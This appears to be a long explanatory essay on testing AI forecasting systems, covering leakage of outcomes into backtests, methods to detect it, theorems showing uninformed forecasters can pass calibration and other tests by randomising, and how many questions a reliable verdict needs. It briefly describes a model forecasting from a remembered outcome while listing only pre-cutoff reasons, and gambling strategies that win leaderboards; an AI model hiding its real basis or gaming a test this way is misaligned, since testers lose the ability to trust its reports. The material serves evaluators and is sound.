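A backtest can leak even if the jump at the cutoff is small. The training data may contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff, so outcomes from those weeks may leak less than older ones. Some events just after the cutoff may also have been nearly decided before it, such as an election with a clear favourite in the polls. Both effects make the jump smaller than the leakage for older events.

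### Comparing with a clean model

The other method, difference-in-differences, compares the tested model with a control model that cannot have learned the outcomes in the test, usually because its training ended earlier. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 on questions before its training cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while the control's score on the same questions worsens from 0.19 to 0.21. The tester attributes the control's change of 0.02 to recency and harder questions. Subtracting it from the tested model's change of 0.05 leaves an estimated inflation of 0.03, so the corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.18.

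The control can be a worse forecaster overall, because the calculation uses only the changes in each model's score. But it assumes that without leakage both scores would change by the same amount, which is hard to guarantee. A model trained much earlier may know so little about the whole period that its score barely drops as its knowledge becomes less recent. The tester will then mistake the effect of the tested model's recency for leakage.

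Zhang and Stadie show how the choice of control can change the estimate for Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model. With GPT-5 as the control, which they chose beforehand because its performance profile was similar, they estimated an inflation of 0.020. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training ended in September 2021, the estimate was 0.055. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero, but a tester free to choose the control could more than double the estimate.

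### Testing the methods with a planted leak

To test whether these methods detect a real leak, Zhang and Stadie created one. They further trained two copies of the Qwen3.5-35B base model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other copy got the same documents with the outcomes removed. They randomly varied the number of documents per question.

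| Documents per question | Improvement in Brier score from knowing the outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | None (−0.003, which is within chance) |
| 1 | About 0.01 |
| 16 | About 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.063 |

A single document per question was enough to gain half of the 0.02 margin in the 100-question example.

Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into fifths by how wrong the clean copy had been, and the gains were largest where the formula predicted. With 64 documents, the gain rose from 0.010 in the fifth with the smallest errors to 0.128 in the fifth with the largest. Across two doses, the formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of the ten groups. They were too high for the most surprising outcomes because the model moved only about 16% of the way towards those outcomes, compared with about half for the easier questions.

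The jump method detected the leak but overestimated its size. At the date where the planted outcomes stopped, the leaked copy's score jumped by 0.052 and the clean copy's by 0.012, the latter within the range expected by chance. Comparing the two copies directly showed that the leak raised the score by 0.024 on average.

The overestimate arose partly because 83% of the outcomes planted in the documents were "no", which taught the leaked copy to lean towards "no" on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, where less than a fifth of the questions resolved "yes". After the cutoff over a third did, and the lean worsened the copy's score by 0.028, which made its earlier performance look better by comparison.

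Even an ideal control does not remove this error. The leaked copy's average score differed by 0.053 between earlier and later questions and the clean copy's by 0.001, so the estimate is again 0.052. This kind of estimate is therefore better for detecting a leak than for deciding how much to correct the score. The size of the error may be specific to this experiment, because outcomes that are spread through ordinary training text would probably cause a weaker lean.

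Zhang and Stadie also applied the methods to models whose leakage is unknown. Using other models as controls, they found no significant jump at the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Difference-in-differences estimates for five models also showed no significant inflation. However, the smallest effects these tests could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11, so they could easily have missed a leak of 0.04, twice the 0.02 margin.

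GPT-5.5 did show a sign of leakage when compared with a cleaner control. Two earlier OpenAI models had submitted live forecasts to ForecastBench before the events happened, so those forecasts could not contain the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The other controls could have hidden this leak, since their own training ran until January 2026 and they may have learned some of the same outcomes. But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the same method gave jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no training had ended. Some leakage is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

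### Checking the reasons claim by claim

These estimates describe a whole set of questions and cannot show which forecast used a leaked fact. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the reasons that a model gives for each forecast. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the reasons into separate factual claims.
2. The checker establishes when each claim first became public, using a web search if necessary. A claim that became public after the as-of date counts as leaked.
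3. The forecasting model answers again with different subsets of the claims. Each claim receives a weight, called its Shapley value, based on how much it changes the forecast's score on average when it is added.
4. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total weight.

One question asked whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5-35B made seven claims in its reasoning. Three were about events in August and were legitimate. The other four were about Musk's settlement with the US financial regulator, which included a $20 million fine. The model had dated the settlement to late August, but a search showed it happened on 29 September. The leakage rate was 46%, the share of the total weight carried by those four claims.

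TimeSPEC, the forecasting system that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, is designed to keep such claims from affecting the forecast. It drafts a forecast using a date-limited search and checks every claim in the draft. If it finds leaked claims, it searches again for replacements and checks those too. It then makes the final forecast from only the question and the approved claims.

Zhang and colleagues compared TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 questions that had all resolved before the models' cutoffs. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B.

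| Method | Leakage rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| The same, with claims checked but no search | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Date-limited search, no claim checking | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

Compared with unchecked search, TimeSPEC removed most of the measured leakage and made the score worse by 0.015. The loss was 0.004 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.003 for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the loss probably comes from removing inflation caused by leakage, and some may come from wrongly rejecting useful evidence. For example, the checker treats a vague date such as "2023" as 31 December 2023, so it can discard a claim that was already public in March.

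On another 827 questions, which resolved after all the models' cutoffs, the leakage rate with unchecked search was 17% to 19%. The models could not have learned those outcomes in training, so the leaks must have come from the search results. TimeSPEC reduced the rate to between 3% and 4%.

Checking the claims hardly changed performance on US Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence is old. It made more difference when Qwen ranked groups of five American shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, just before the pandemic. On the ranking scale, a random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

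| Method | Leakage rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 26% | 0.704 |
| Date-limited search, no claim checking | 73% | 0.724 |
| TimeSPEC | 12% | 0.613 |

In one group, the model followed the instruction method and ranked five healthcare shares perfectly. Its reasons included Moderna's work on a coronavirus vaccine in January 2020.

Zhang and colleagues say an honest analyst could have produced TimeSPEC's result before the pandemic, which is doubtful. Some of the ranking may have been predictable from earlier information, but TimeSPEC still had a leakage rate of 12%, and the model making the final forecast had the pandemic in its training data. A model can also remember an outcome, forecast it, and list only reasons that were public before the cutoff date. The method would then detect no leakage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system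 blocks the leaked knowledge but doesn't remove it from the model.

Claim checking also takes a lot of computation. Measuring the weights takes up to 256 extra forecasts if the reasons contain eight claims or fewer, and up to 1,200 if they contain more. TimeSPEC can produce a forecast without these weights, but it still needs additional searches, a check of every claim and sometimes a second draft. A developer who wants to run thousands of questions after every small change may find claim checking too slow, and could apply it to a random sample instead.

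### Models trained only on older text

A developer can prevent a model from remembering outcomes by training it only on text from before a chosen date. Time Machine GPT (2024), ChronoGPT (2025) and DatedGPT (2026) take this approach. If the dates of the training texts are right, the model cannot know a later outcome, so there is no memory of it to measure or block. The dates need as much care as they do in a search tool, because a page like the one about NATO would add information from 2023 to training text that is supposed to end in 2020.

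Zhang and colleagues note that this approach requires a new training run for every cutoff and works only for models the tester can train. A backtest with a different as-of date each month would need twelve models a year, or one model whose knowledge was up to a year out of date. A date-limited model still needs a clean search tool to read the news.

The main limitation is that the results apply only to the model the tester trained. Zhang and Stadie point out that such a model cannot replace an existing frontier model, whose developer would have to retrain it from scratch on older text. A clean backtest of ChronoGPT would therefore be no evidence of how well GPT-5.5 forecasts.

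## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass even a test with no leaks. Economists who study this problem usually imagine a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob, who gives a probability of rain every day. Bob either knows the true probabilities or knows nothing about the weather, and Alice can't tell which. Bob knows how Alice will test him.

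### Calibration without knowledge

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved a result that made calibration look like a fair test. Suppose Bob forecasts with the true probabilities and sees each day's weather before making the next forecast. In the long run it will rain on 70% of the days he gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability he keeps using, whatever process produces the weather. So after a long enough test, Alice can fail forecasters who are badly calibrated without knowing any meteorology, and she will almost never fail a true expert.

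*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, 1997) points out that, by this theorem, a forecaster who reasons consistently from any starting beliefs gives a probability of zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. Bob will be certain of his own calibration even if his beliefs are badly wrong, so his confidence gives Alice no evidence that he is calibrated.

Suppose now that Bob knows nothing and follows a fixed rule that turns past weather into a forecast. An opponent who knows the rule could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and Bob's Brier score could not be better than 0.25. Real weather doesn't behave like this, but the example shows that no fixed rule is calibrated on every possible sequence.

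Bob can still pass the test by choosing his forecasts partly at random. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who does this can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. The opponent may know Bob's procedure and all his past forecasts, but must choose each day's weather before Bob randomly picks that day's forecast.

Foster later published a simpler procedure in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*. It works roughly as follows:

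1. Bob divides the scale from 0% to 100% into ten equal ranges and uses only their midpoints (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) as forecasts.
2. For each midpoint, he records how often he has used it and how often it then rained. If he has said 45% on 20 days, the range from 40% to 50% allows 8 to 10 rainy days. With 13 rainy days, he has a surplus of 3. With 6, he would have a shortage of 2.
3. If any midpoint has neither a surplus nor a shortage, he forecasts that one. This includes midpoints he has never used.
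4. Otherwise, he finds two neighbouring midpoints where the lower one has a surplus and the upper one a shortage. He picks one of them at random, and the chance of picking each is proportional to the error of the other.

Step 4 always works because 5% can't have a shortage and 95% can't have a surplus, so somewhere between them a surplus must give way to a shortage.

Suppose it has rained 3 days more than forecast on the days Bob said 45%, and 1 day less than forecast on the days he said 55%. Bob now says 45% with probability 1/4 and 55% with probability 3/4. If it rains, the surplus at 45% grows by half a day if he said 45%, and the shortage at 55% shrinks by half a day if he said 55%. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. In either case, the two effects cancel when each is weighted by the size of the existing error and the probability of that forecast (3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1 × 3/4 × 1/2),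 so the opponent gains nothing by choosing rain or sun.

Because of this balance, the sum of the squared errors grows by at most 1 a day on average. After T days, the expected surplus or shortage at any midpoint is therefore at most √T days. This limit is 100 days out of 10,000, or 1%, but 10 days out of 100, or 10%, so the guarantee is weak in a short test. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that such procedures cannot, in general, guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/√T.

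Alice could make the test stricter by checking calibration on selected days. In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet ones forever. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on the odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecaster would fail a check of those days alone. However, they report that there is a random procedure that will eventually pass every such check a computer could carry out.

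### Why every finite test has the same weakness

Bob can also pass tests other than calibration without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose Alice tests him for two days and fails him only if he is on the wrong side of 50% both times, with a forecast of exactly 50% counting as a prediction of rain. If Bob knows the true probabilities, he is wrong on each day with a probability of at most 1/2, so he passes with a probability of at least 3/4, whatever the weather process.

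If Bob knows nothing, he can flip a fair coin each morning and forecast 60% if it lands heads and 40% if it lands tails. The table compares this with a fixed forecast.

| Weather on the two days | Bob says 60% both times | Bob flips a coin each day |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain | Passes | Passes with probability 3/4 |
| Rain, dry | Passes | Passes with probability 3/4 |
| Dry, rain | Passes | Passes with probability 3/4 |
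| Dry, dry | Fails | Passes with probability 3/4 |

Whatever the weather does, flipping a coin gives Bob the same guaranteed chance of passing that the test gives a true expert. Alice could fail him for a single mistake, which would cut his chance to 1/4, but it would also cut a true expert's chance to 1/4 if rain really has a 50% chance each day. A longer test has the same problem. If Alice requires at least 40 correct days out of 100, Bob passes about 98% of the time, and so does a true expert facing the same 50% chance of rain.

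Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this happens with every test that meets two conditions. The test must give a verdict after a fixed number of days, based on the forecasts and outcomes. It must also have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, whatever they are. An ignorant forecaster then has a random strategy that passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. In the two-day example, ε is 1/4.

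The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and an imaginary opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. Bob wins if he passes.

1. Suppose Nature has to announce first how it will choose the weather, including any use of dice. The announcement implies a probability of rain for each day, given the weather so far. Bob can use these as his forecasts. Since they are the true probabilities, he wins with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
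2. The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Under conditions that a finite test meets, it makes no difference which player announces a strategy first, provided both may randomise.
3. Bob must therefore have a random strategy that he could announce first and still win with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever Nature does. That includes choosing any particular sequence of weather.

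The argument shows that a winning strategy exists but not how to find it. The test is weak because Alice has promised to accept the truth even if it is pure chance, so she has to be lenient enough to accept someone who is only guessing.

Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help. Foster and Vohra point out that if Alice draws her test from a list and Bob knows the odds of each, he can treat the whole draw as a single known test. Alice may gain something if he doesn't know the odds. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) imagine four tests, one for each possible two-day sequence of outcomes. Bob fails a test only if its sequence occurs and his theory gave that sequence a probability below 5/8. A true expert passes any of the tests with probability at least 3/8.

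No theory can give 5/8 or more to two different sequences, so however Bob randomises, there is at least one sequence to which he gives 5/8 or more with probability at most 1/4. If Alice knows how he randomises, she can choose the test for that sequence, and he has at most a 1/4 chance of passing if it occurs. If Bob instead knows how Alice chooses, he can raise his chance of passing back to about 3/8.

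Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that more data doesn't solve the problem if the amount is limited. For any number of days Bob chooses in advance, he can randomise so that he probably won't be rejected within that time. This holds even if he has to hand over a complete theory on the first day, with a forecast for every day under every possible history.

### Theories that could be refuted

Alice could try to screen out forecasters who know nothing by applying Popper's criterion and refusing any theory that no observation can contradict. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) examines this idea as a contract between Alice and Bob. Alice pays Bob a small reward for a theory that rules out some events, and Bob pays a large penalty if one of them happens.

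Their simplest case is an urn containing balls of several colours. Suppose there are 20 colours, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 10. Bob must name a colour that Alice will not draw. If he has seen the urn, he names the rarest colour, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn, so he expects to gain at least 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. If he has not seen it, he names a colour at random. Whichever colour Alice draws, there is a 1 in 20 chance that he named it, so he also expects to gain 0.5, and Alice's contract still attracts him.

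The same trick works when Alice can collect data forever. For daily weather, Bob divides the future into blocks of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on. For each block, he picks one exact sequence of wet and dry days at random and declares it impossible. Alice can always point to a future observation that would refute his theory. But the chance that the weather matches the forbidden sequence is 1 in 1,024 for the first block and 1 in 2,048 for the second, and the chances for all the blocks add up to 1 in 512. So Bob has more than a 99.8% chance of never being refuted, whatever the weather, even though he knows nothing about it.

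Here, a theory is falsifiable only if it gives some event a probability of zero. The result shows that Alice learns little from the mere possibility of refutation when a theorist can choose which risks to take, which is close to Mayo's point about severity. Because this definition is strict, the result does not show that every attempt at refutation is useless.

Olszewski and Sandroni found that some other contracts with penalties do separate experts from guessers. One uses Popper's example of white swans. Bob names a number, and Alice pays him 0.1 at the start. He pays 1 if the observations begin with at least that many white swans in a row, followed by a swan of another colour. The number must be large enough that his theory gives this at most a 5% chance, so an informed Bob expects to gain at least 0.05. An ignorant Bob can pick his number at random, but some run of white swans will be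 longer than nearly all the numbers he might have picked. If the observations begin with that run and a swan of another colour follows, he expects to lose.

This contract deters an ignorant Bob only if he judges it by the worst possible sequence, and exposing him may take an extremely long run of data. Contracts that only reward Bob when the data agree with his theory cannot separate an informed Bob from an ignorant one, under the paper's technical conditions. Olszewski and Sandroni take this contrast as support for Popper's view that refutation is a better guide than confirmation.

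Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, defend the original criterion by assuming that an informed expert can acquire further information. If an expert who investigates the urn can always find a colour with a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less, Alice can raise the penalty to 100. The expert still expects to gain at least 0.9, while someone who picks one of the 20 colours at random expects to lose 4. Demanding a refutable theory is therefore more useful when only experts can find out what is nearly impossible.

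### Comparing two forecasters

The impossibility results above concern a single forecaster. If Alice has two forecasters and knows that one of them is informed, she can find out which. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a test for this. For each forecaster, Alice multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened each day, then picks the forecaster with the larger product.

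Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half. Only the expert knows which days are which and forecasts accordingly, while the rival says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, so a calibration test can't separate them. Multiplying the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes usually does. Over 20 days, the expert will typically be on the right side of 50% on 18, which gives a product of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1². The rival's product is 0.5²⁰, about 1,570 times smaller. The expert ends up with the smaller product only after being right on 14 days or fewer, which has a probability of about 1%.

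The rival can't use the minimax argument here. When only one forecaster was being tested, knowing the odds with which Nature picks a weather process was as good as knowing the process, because the forecaster could turn those odds into correct forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that this no longer works when the other forecaster knows which process Nature has picked. They also show that the test reaches any desired reliability in a fixed time, although it can't distinguish two forecasters whose forecasts are nearly the same.

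Metaculus's head-to-head score makes this comparison one question at a time, so adding up the scores shows which product is larger.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a different comparison, called cross-calibration. Alice groups the days by the pair of forecasts she received. On days when one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%, the long-run frequency of rain can't match both, so at least one of them will fail if they keep disagreeing in this way. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run whatever the others do. A false expert fails unless the true weather process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense, which is not the same as being improbable.

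Cross-calibration needs a lot of data, since two forecasters who each use ten probabilities can produce 100 combinations. It can also take arbitrarily long to expose a false expert. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk presents a similar result, in which a statistical tester will discredit at least one of two forecasters unless their forecasts for the future become almost identical. He notes that this result also gives no bound for any finite time.

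Both kinds of comparison are weaker if nobody is informed. The likelihood test still picks a winner, because it was designed only to choose between two people. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version usually exposes all but one of several false experts, but it also rejects some true ones. It assumes that the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices, since false experts who did could act as one and pass together. Two AI forecasters built on the same language model may come close to acting as one without anyone intending it, because they will tend to agree and leave Alice few disagreements to check.

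### Ruling out some possible truths

Alice can also gain power by assuming something about the weather. If she knows that only two processes are possible and that the data will clearly distinguish them, an ignorant Bob has to guess which one is true. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the best chance of passing he can then guarantee is only slightly more than one half.

They also give an example with a much weaker assumption, that the true daily probabilities are, on average, some distance from 50%. Bob passes only if his forecasts gave the actual outcomes a probability many times higher than a constant forecast of 50% would. If Alice requires a factor of 10 over 20 days, the expert from the earlier example must be right on at least 16 days, which happens about 96% of the time.

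If rain were a fair coin toss, the ratio of an ignorant Bob's product to the reference's would average 1 whatever strategy he used, so it could reach 10 at most a tenth of the time. Some sequence must therefore exist on which he passes with a probability of at most 1/10. A permitted process could produce that sequence, so no strategy guarantees him a better chance. However, a true expert will also usually fail if the weather is a coin toss. Olszewski and Sandroni avoid this problem by assuming that it isn't one.

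Other restrictions work in a similar way:

- Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, assume that an expert can learn the process from data and will eventually need to learn no more. The expert must name a date by which this will have happened, and then make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An ignorant forecaster can't manipulate the test.
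- Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias nobody knows. They construct a test that accepts correct forecasts and that a false forecaster can't manipulate, though it needs unlimited data.
- *Claim Validation* (2014) requires experts to accept that a general claim, such as "all swans are white", is probably true once it has enough evidence behind it. Experts who may stay sceptical forever can evade rejection, but those who must accept such claims can't.
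- Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives Alice beliefs of her own, which she updates as data arrive. Her test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability according to those beliefs. It rejects some true experts, namely those whose probabilities she would soon have learned without them.

Stewart's test is the closest of these to a harness with a good reference forecast, because it measures whether the expert adds anything to what the tester could work out alone.

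### Limited computers and unlimited data

Sandroni proved that a strategy exists, but Bob also has to be able to compute it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra based a test on this difficulty in a 2009 paper, which Foster and Vohra describe in their survey. Their test treats the outcomes as a long string of digits that may contain a number followed by its factors, such as 8,633 followed by 89 and 97. If the factors are correct and Bob gave them a low probability, he fails. A true expert knows what is coming, but an ignorant Bob could pass reliably only if he could factorise very large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

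This protects a specially designed test, but not calibration. Foster's procedure needs only a short record of past forecasts and a little arithmetic each day, so Bob could do it by hand.

According to Foster and Vohra, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test can also resist manipulation if it never has to end. In their test, Bob must state his complete theory at the start. The test assigns each theory a set of infinite sequences that is certain to contain the outcome if the theory is true, and that few other theories share. Bob fails if the actual sequence lies outside his theory's set. Olszewski and Sandroni found that a forecaster could still pass the first version by randomising. A modified version prevented this but relied on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that standard mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. In *A nonmanipulable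 test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that doesn't need the hypothesis.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test Bob can't manipulate must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed, such as what he would say on Thursday if it rained on Wednesday. Shmaya proved that if Alice uses only the forecasts Bob actually makes, he can manipulate practically any test she could define, even with infinite data. Alice could get the hypothetical forecasts from a frozen AI system by running it on invented histories, which would be hard to do with a person.

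But she would still have to wait, and there is no single deadline by which every ignorant strategy will have failed. The test is also limited even if she can wait forever. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if Bob picks any one probability law for the weather, he can randomise his forecasts so that he will probably pass on nearly all the sequences that are likely under that law. Infinite tests are an exception to the impossibility in principle, but they are of little use to someone who needs a verdict this year.

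### How far this applies to a real harness

The theorems assume that the tester wants to accept anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are. A harness with a demanding pass rule can reject such a forecaster. In the 100-question example, the system must beat a constant forecast of 30% by 0.02. If each event independently has a 30% chance and nobody can know more than that, a forecaster who knows this will give 30% every time, tie with the constant forecast and fail. This is the right verdict because the claim was that the system forecasts better than the base rate.

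Dropping the promise that the true probabilities will pass protects the tester from forecasters who know nothing. If the events are independent and each has a 30% chance of happening, no strategy has an expected Brier score below 0.21, so a forecaster without information can reach 0.19 only by luck. The minimax argument doesn't apply because its first step relies on that promise.

It does apply to a long-running test that measures only calibration. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, conclude that a tester who wants to identify expertise should use the Brier score instead, because forecasters can always make their calibration error small. In the long run, a forecaster who uses Foster's procedure will roughly match the base rate's Brier score, or do better if the groups happen to differ, but is not guaranteed to beat it by a margin.

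That procedure also needs feedback, so it works in a test like FutureSim, where the system sees outcomes as the days pass, but not when a system must answer all 100 questions before any resolve. Feedback also lets an ignorant system learn the base rate during the test. If the reference forecast stays fixed at a bad early estimate, the system can beat it with no other knowledge, so the tester should update the reference with the same outcomes. Withholding feedback doesn't fix every test, since the coin-flipper in the two-day example needed none.

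A system tested against a public reference forecast can see its rival's forecasts. Foster and Vohra warn that a forecaster who knows both these and the method of comparison effectively knows the whole test. If the system only had to do no worse than the reference, it could pass by copying it, which the required margin prevents.

The theorems do limit what a tester can conclude from a score alone. Foster and Vohra consider a tester who accepts forecasts if their logarithmic score is as good as that of the true probabilities, and point out that the tester would need to know in advance how predictable the events are. The same is true of the Brier score. An average of 0.21 is the best anyone can expect on independent events with a 30% chance, but it is a poor result if better information could have shown how most of them would turn out. A tester who doesn't know which case applies can say that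 one system forecast better than another, or better than the base rate, but not that its probabilities were the true ones.

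## How many outcomes does a verdict need?

Even a fair comparison between two forecasters can give the wrong verdict by chance. In the 100-question example, suppose the events that the system puts at 80% happen 54.5% of the time, and those it puts at 10% happen 19.5% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.21, the same as the constant 30% forecast's. If the events are independent, the system will still beat that forecast by the required 0.02 in about one test in four. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester would need about 620 questions.

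The 100-question test is much better at recognising a strong system. One with a true lead of 0.065 passes about 95% of the time.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

Most of the variation in a forecaster's scores comes from the questions, so the tester can reduce the effect of luck by giving both systems the same questions, subtracting one score from the other on each, and averaging the differences. If one system gives an outsider a 10% chance of winning an election and another gives 15%, and the outsider wins, they score 0.81 and about 0.72. Both scores are very bad, but they differ by only 0.09.

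FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same questions in two kinds of agent software, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91. If both sets had the same variance, testing each version on separate questions would have taken about 11 times as many questions per version to measure the difference between them with the same precision.

FutureSearch calculates the uncertainty of such a difference by bootstrapping. It draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test contains, and then averages their score differences. It does this many times, and the range of the middle 95% of the averages is the 95% confidence interval.

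On BTF-3, the company's backtest of resolved questions, its system led the best single-model agent in the comparison by 0.010, with a margin of about ±0.003 on 1,810 shared questions. That lead is very unlikely to be luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by only 0.0005. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 85% of the time. They are statistically tied, meaning that one may be slightly better but the test can't show which.

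### Working out the number of questions

A tester can use the ±0.003 to estimate how many questions another comparison would need. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The standard deviation is therefore about

0.003 ÷ 1.96 × √1,810 ≈ 0.065.

Suppose the tester wants a 5% chance of a false alarm when the systems are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d. The number of independent questions needed is

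n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.065 ÷ d)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

| True difference in score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | About 330 |
| 0.005 | About 1,300 |
| 0.002 | About 8,300 |
| 0.0005 | About 130,000 |

Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring tournament, so scoring 8,300 would take about 28 tournaments of that size. On BTF-3, forecasting 8,300 questions at $1 each would cost about $8,300 per system.

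FutureSearch puts little weight on comparisons that use a few dozen live questions, and the formula supports this. With 50 questions, a true lead of 0.010 has only about a 19% chance of producing a statistically significant result. A significant result would also overstate the lead, because the measured lead has to be at least 0.018 to be significant, almost twice the true one.

The standard deviation of 0.065 applies to two strong systems that usually give similar forecasts. A system's forecasts differ much more from a constant base rate. In the 100-question example, when the system scores 0.145, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.28. Detecting a true lead of 0.02 would then take about 1,500 questions. A tester should estimate this standard deviation from earlier forecasts before fixing the number of questions in the plan.

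### Questions settled by the same event

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a test has ten questions about one election, a system that misjudges the election may do badly on all ten. The problem depends on how correlated the score differences are across questions, so it is worst when the two systems disagree about the shared event.

Suppose a test has 500 questions in 50 groups of ten, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

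1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

The test therefore carries as much information as about 180 independent questions (500 ÷ 2.8). Detecting a difference of 0.010 would take about 930 questions, though the tester might have thought 500 was plenty.

Adding questions about the same event helps very little. If every question in a test depends on one election and the correlation between questions is 0.2, a thousand questions provide only about as much information as five independent ones. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that in the extreme case, where all the events are copies of one another, the first event contains all the information, so no contest rule can reliably find the best forecaster, however many events are added.

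To get a realistic interval, the tester can bootstrap groups instead of questions. Each draw takes a whole group, so a draw that includes the election includes all ten questions about it. The plan should define the groups in advance, since a developer who knows the results could choose the grouping that gives the narrowest interval. FutureSearch describes drawing individual questions, which would make its margin too small if many of them share events. If BTF-3 had the same grouping as the invented test, its margin of ±0.003 would become about ±0.005, and the lead of 0.010 would still be clear.

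Some events affect almost every group. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the Covid-19 pandemic and recommend testing on several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the dates when the questions resolve have to differ. If a system forecasts both spring 2025 and autumn 2025 from September 2024, the American election can distort both tests. Making the second set of forecasts in February 2025 lets the system take the election result into account.

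Collecting enough outcomes is getting harder for backtests of new models. Paleka and colleagues found that training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and that developers are replacing models sooner, which leaves a shorter period of usable questions for each model.

### Why the winner is probably overrated

Forecasting contests and leaderboards draw attention to whichever system comes first. A system usually needs both skill and luck to win, so the winner's score will probably be worse on the next set of questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

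Suppose 100 equally good systems answer 300 independent questions, and each system's differences from the field's average have the standard deviation of 0.065 found above. Luck will shift each system's average score by about 0.004. The luckiest of the 100 will typically beat the field's average by about 0.009, nearly as much as FutureSearch's system led its closest rival on BTF-3. The tester can remove this bias by scoring the winner again on new questions, as Metaculus did by choosing its ten best bots on questions that the human Pros had not answered.

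Correlated questions also make it easier for a gambler to finish first. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins, but the same numbers can describe an election. Candidates A and B are equally likely to win. If A wins, each of many later events has a 2/3 chance of happening, and if B wins, a 1/3 chance. An honest forecaster gives every event 50%. One gambler forecasts as if A has already won, and another as if B has. The table shows each forecaster's expected logarithmic score per question, where lower is better.

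| Forecaster | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on A, says 67% every time | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Bets on B, says 33% every time | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Honest, says 50% every time | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but with 100 questions, one of the gamblers comes first about 96% of the time. Someone who cares only about first place should therefore bet on the election, even though the logarithmic score is proper.

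A pass rule can create the same temptation. Suppose the system has to beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.02 on the Brier score. The honest forecaster will tie with that forecast and fail. A gambler will pass about a third of the time with 100 questions, and nearly half the time with many more. If the tester requires a pass in four separate periods, each with its own unpredictable event, the gambler's chance of passing falls to 1 in 16 at most.

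### Evidence that contestants distort their forecasts

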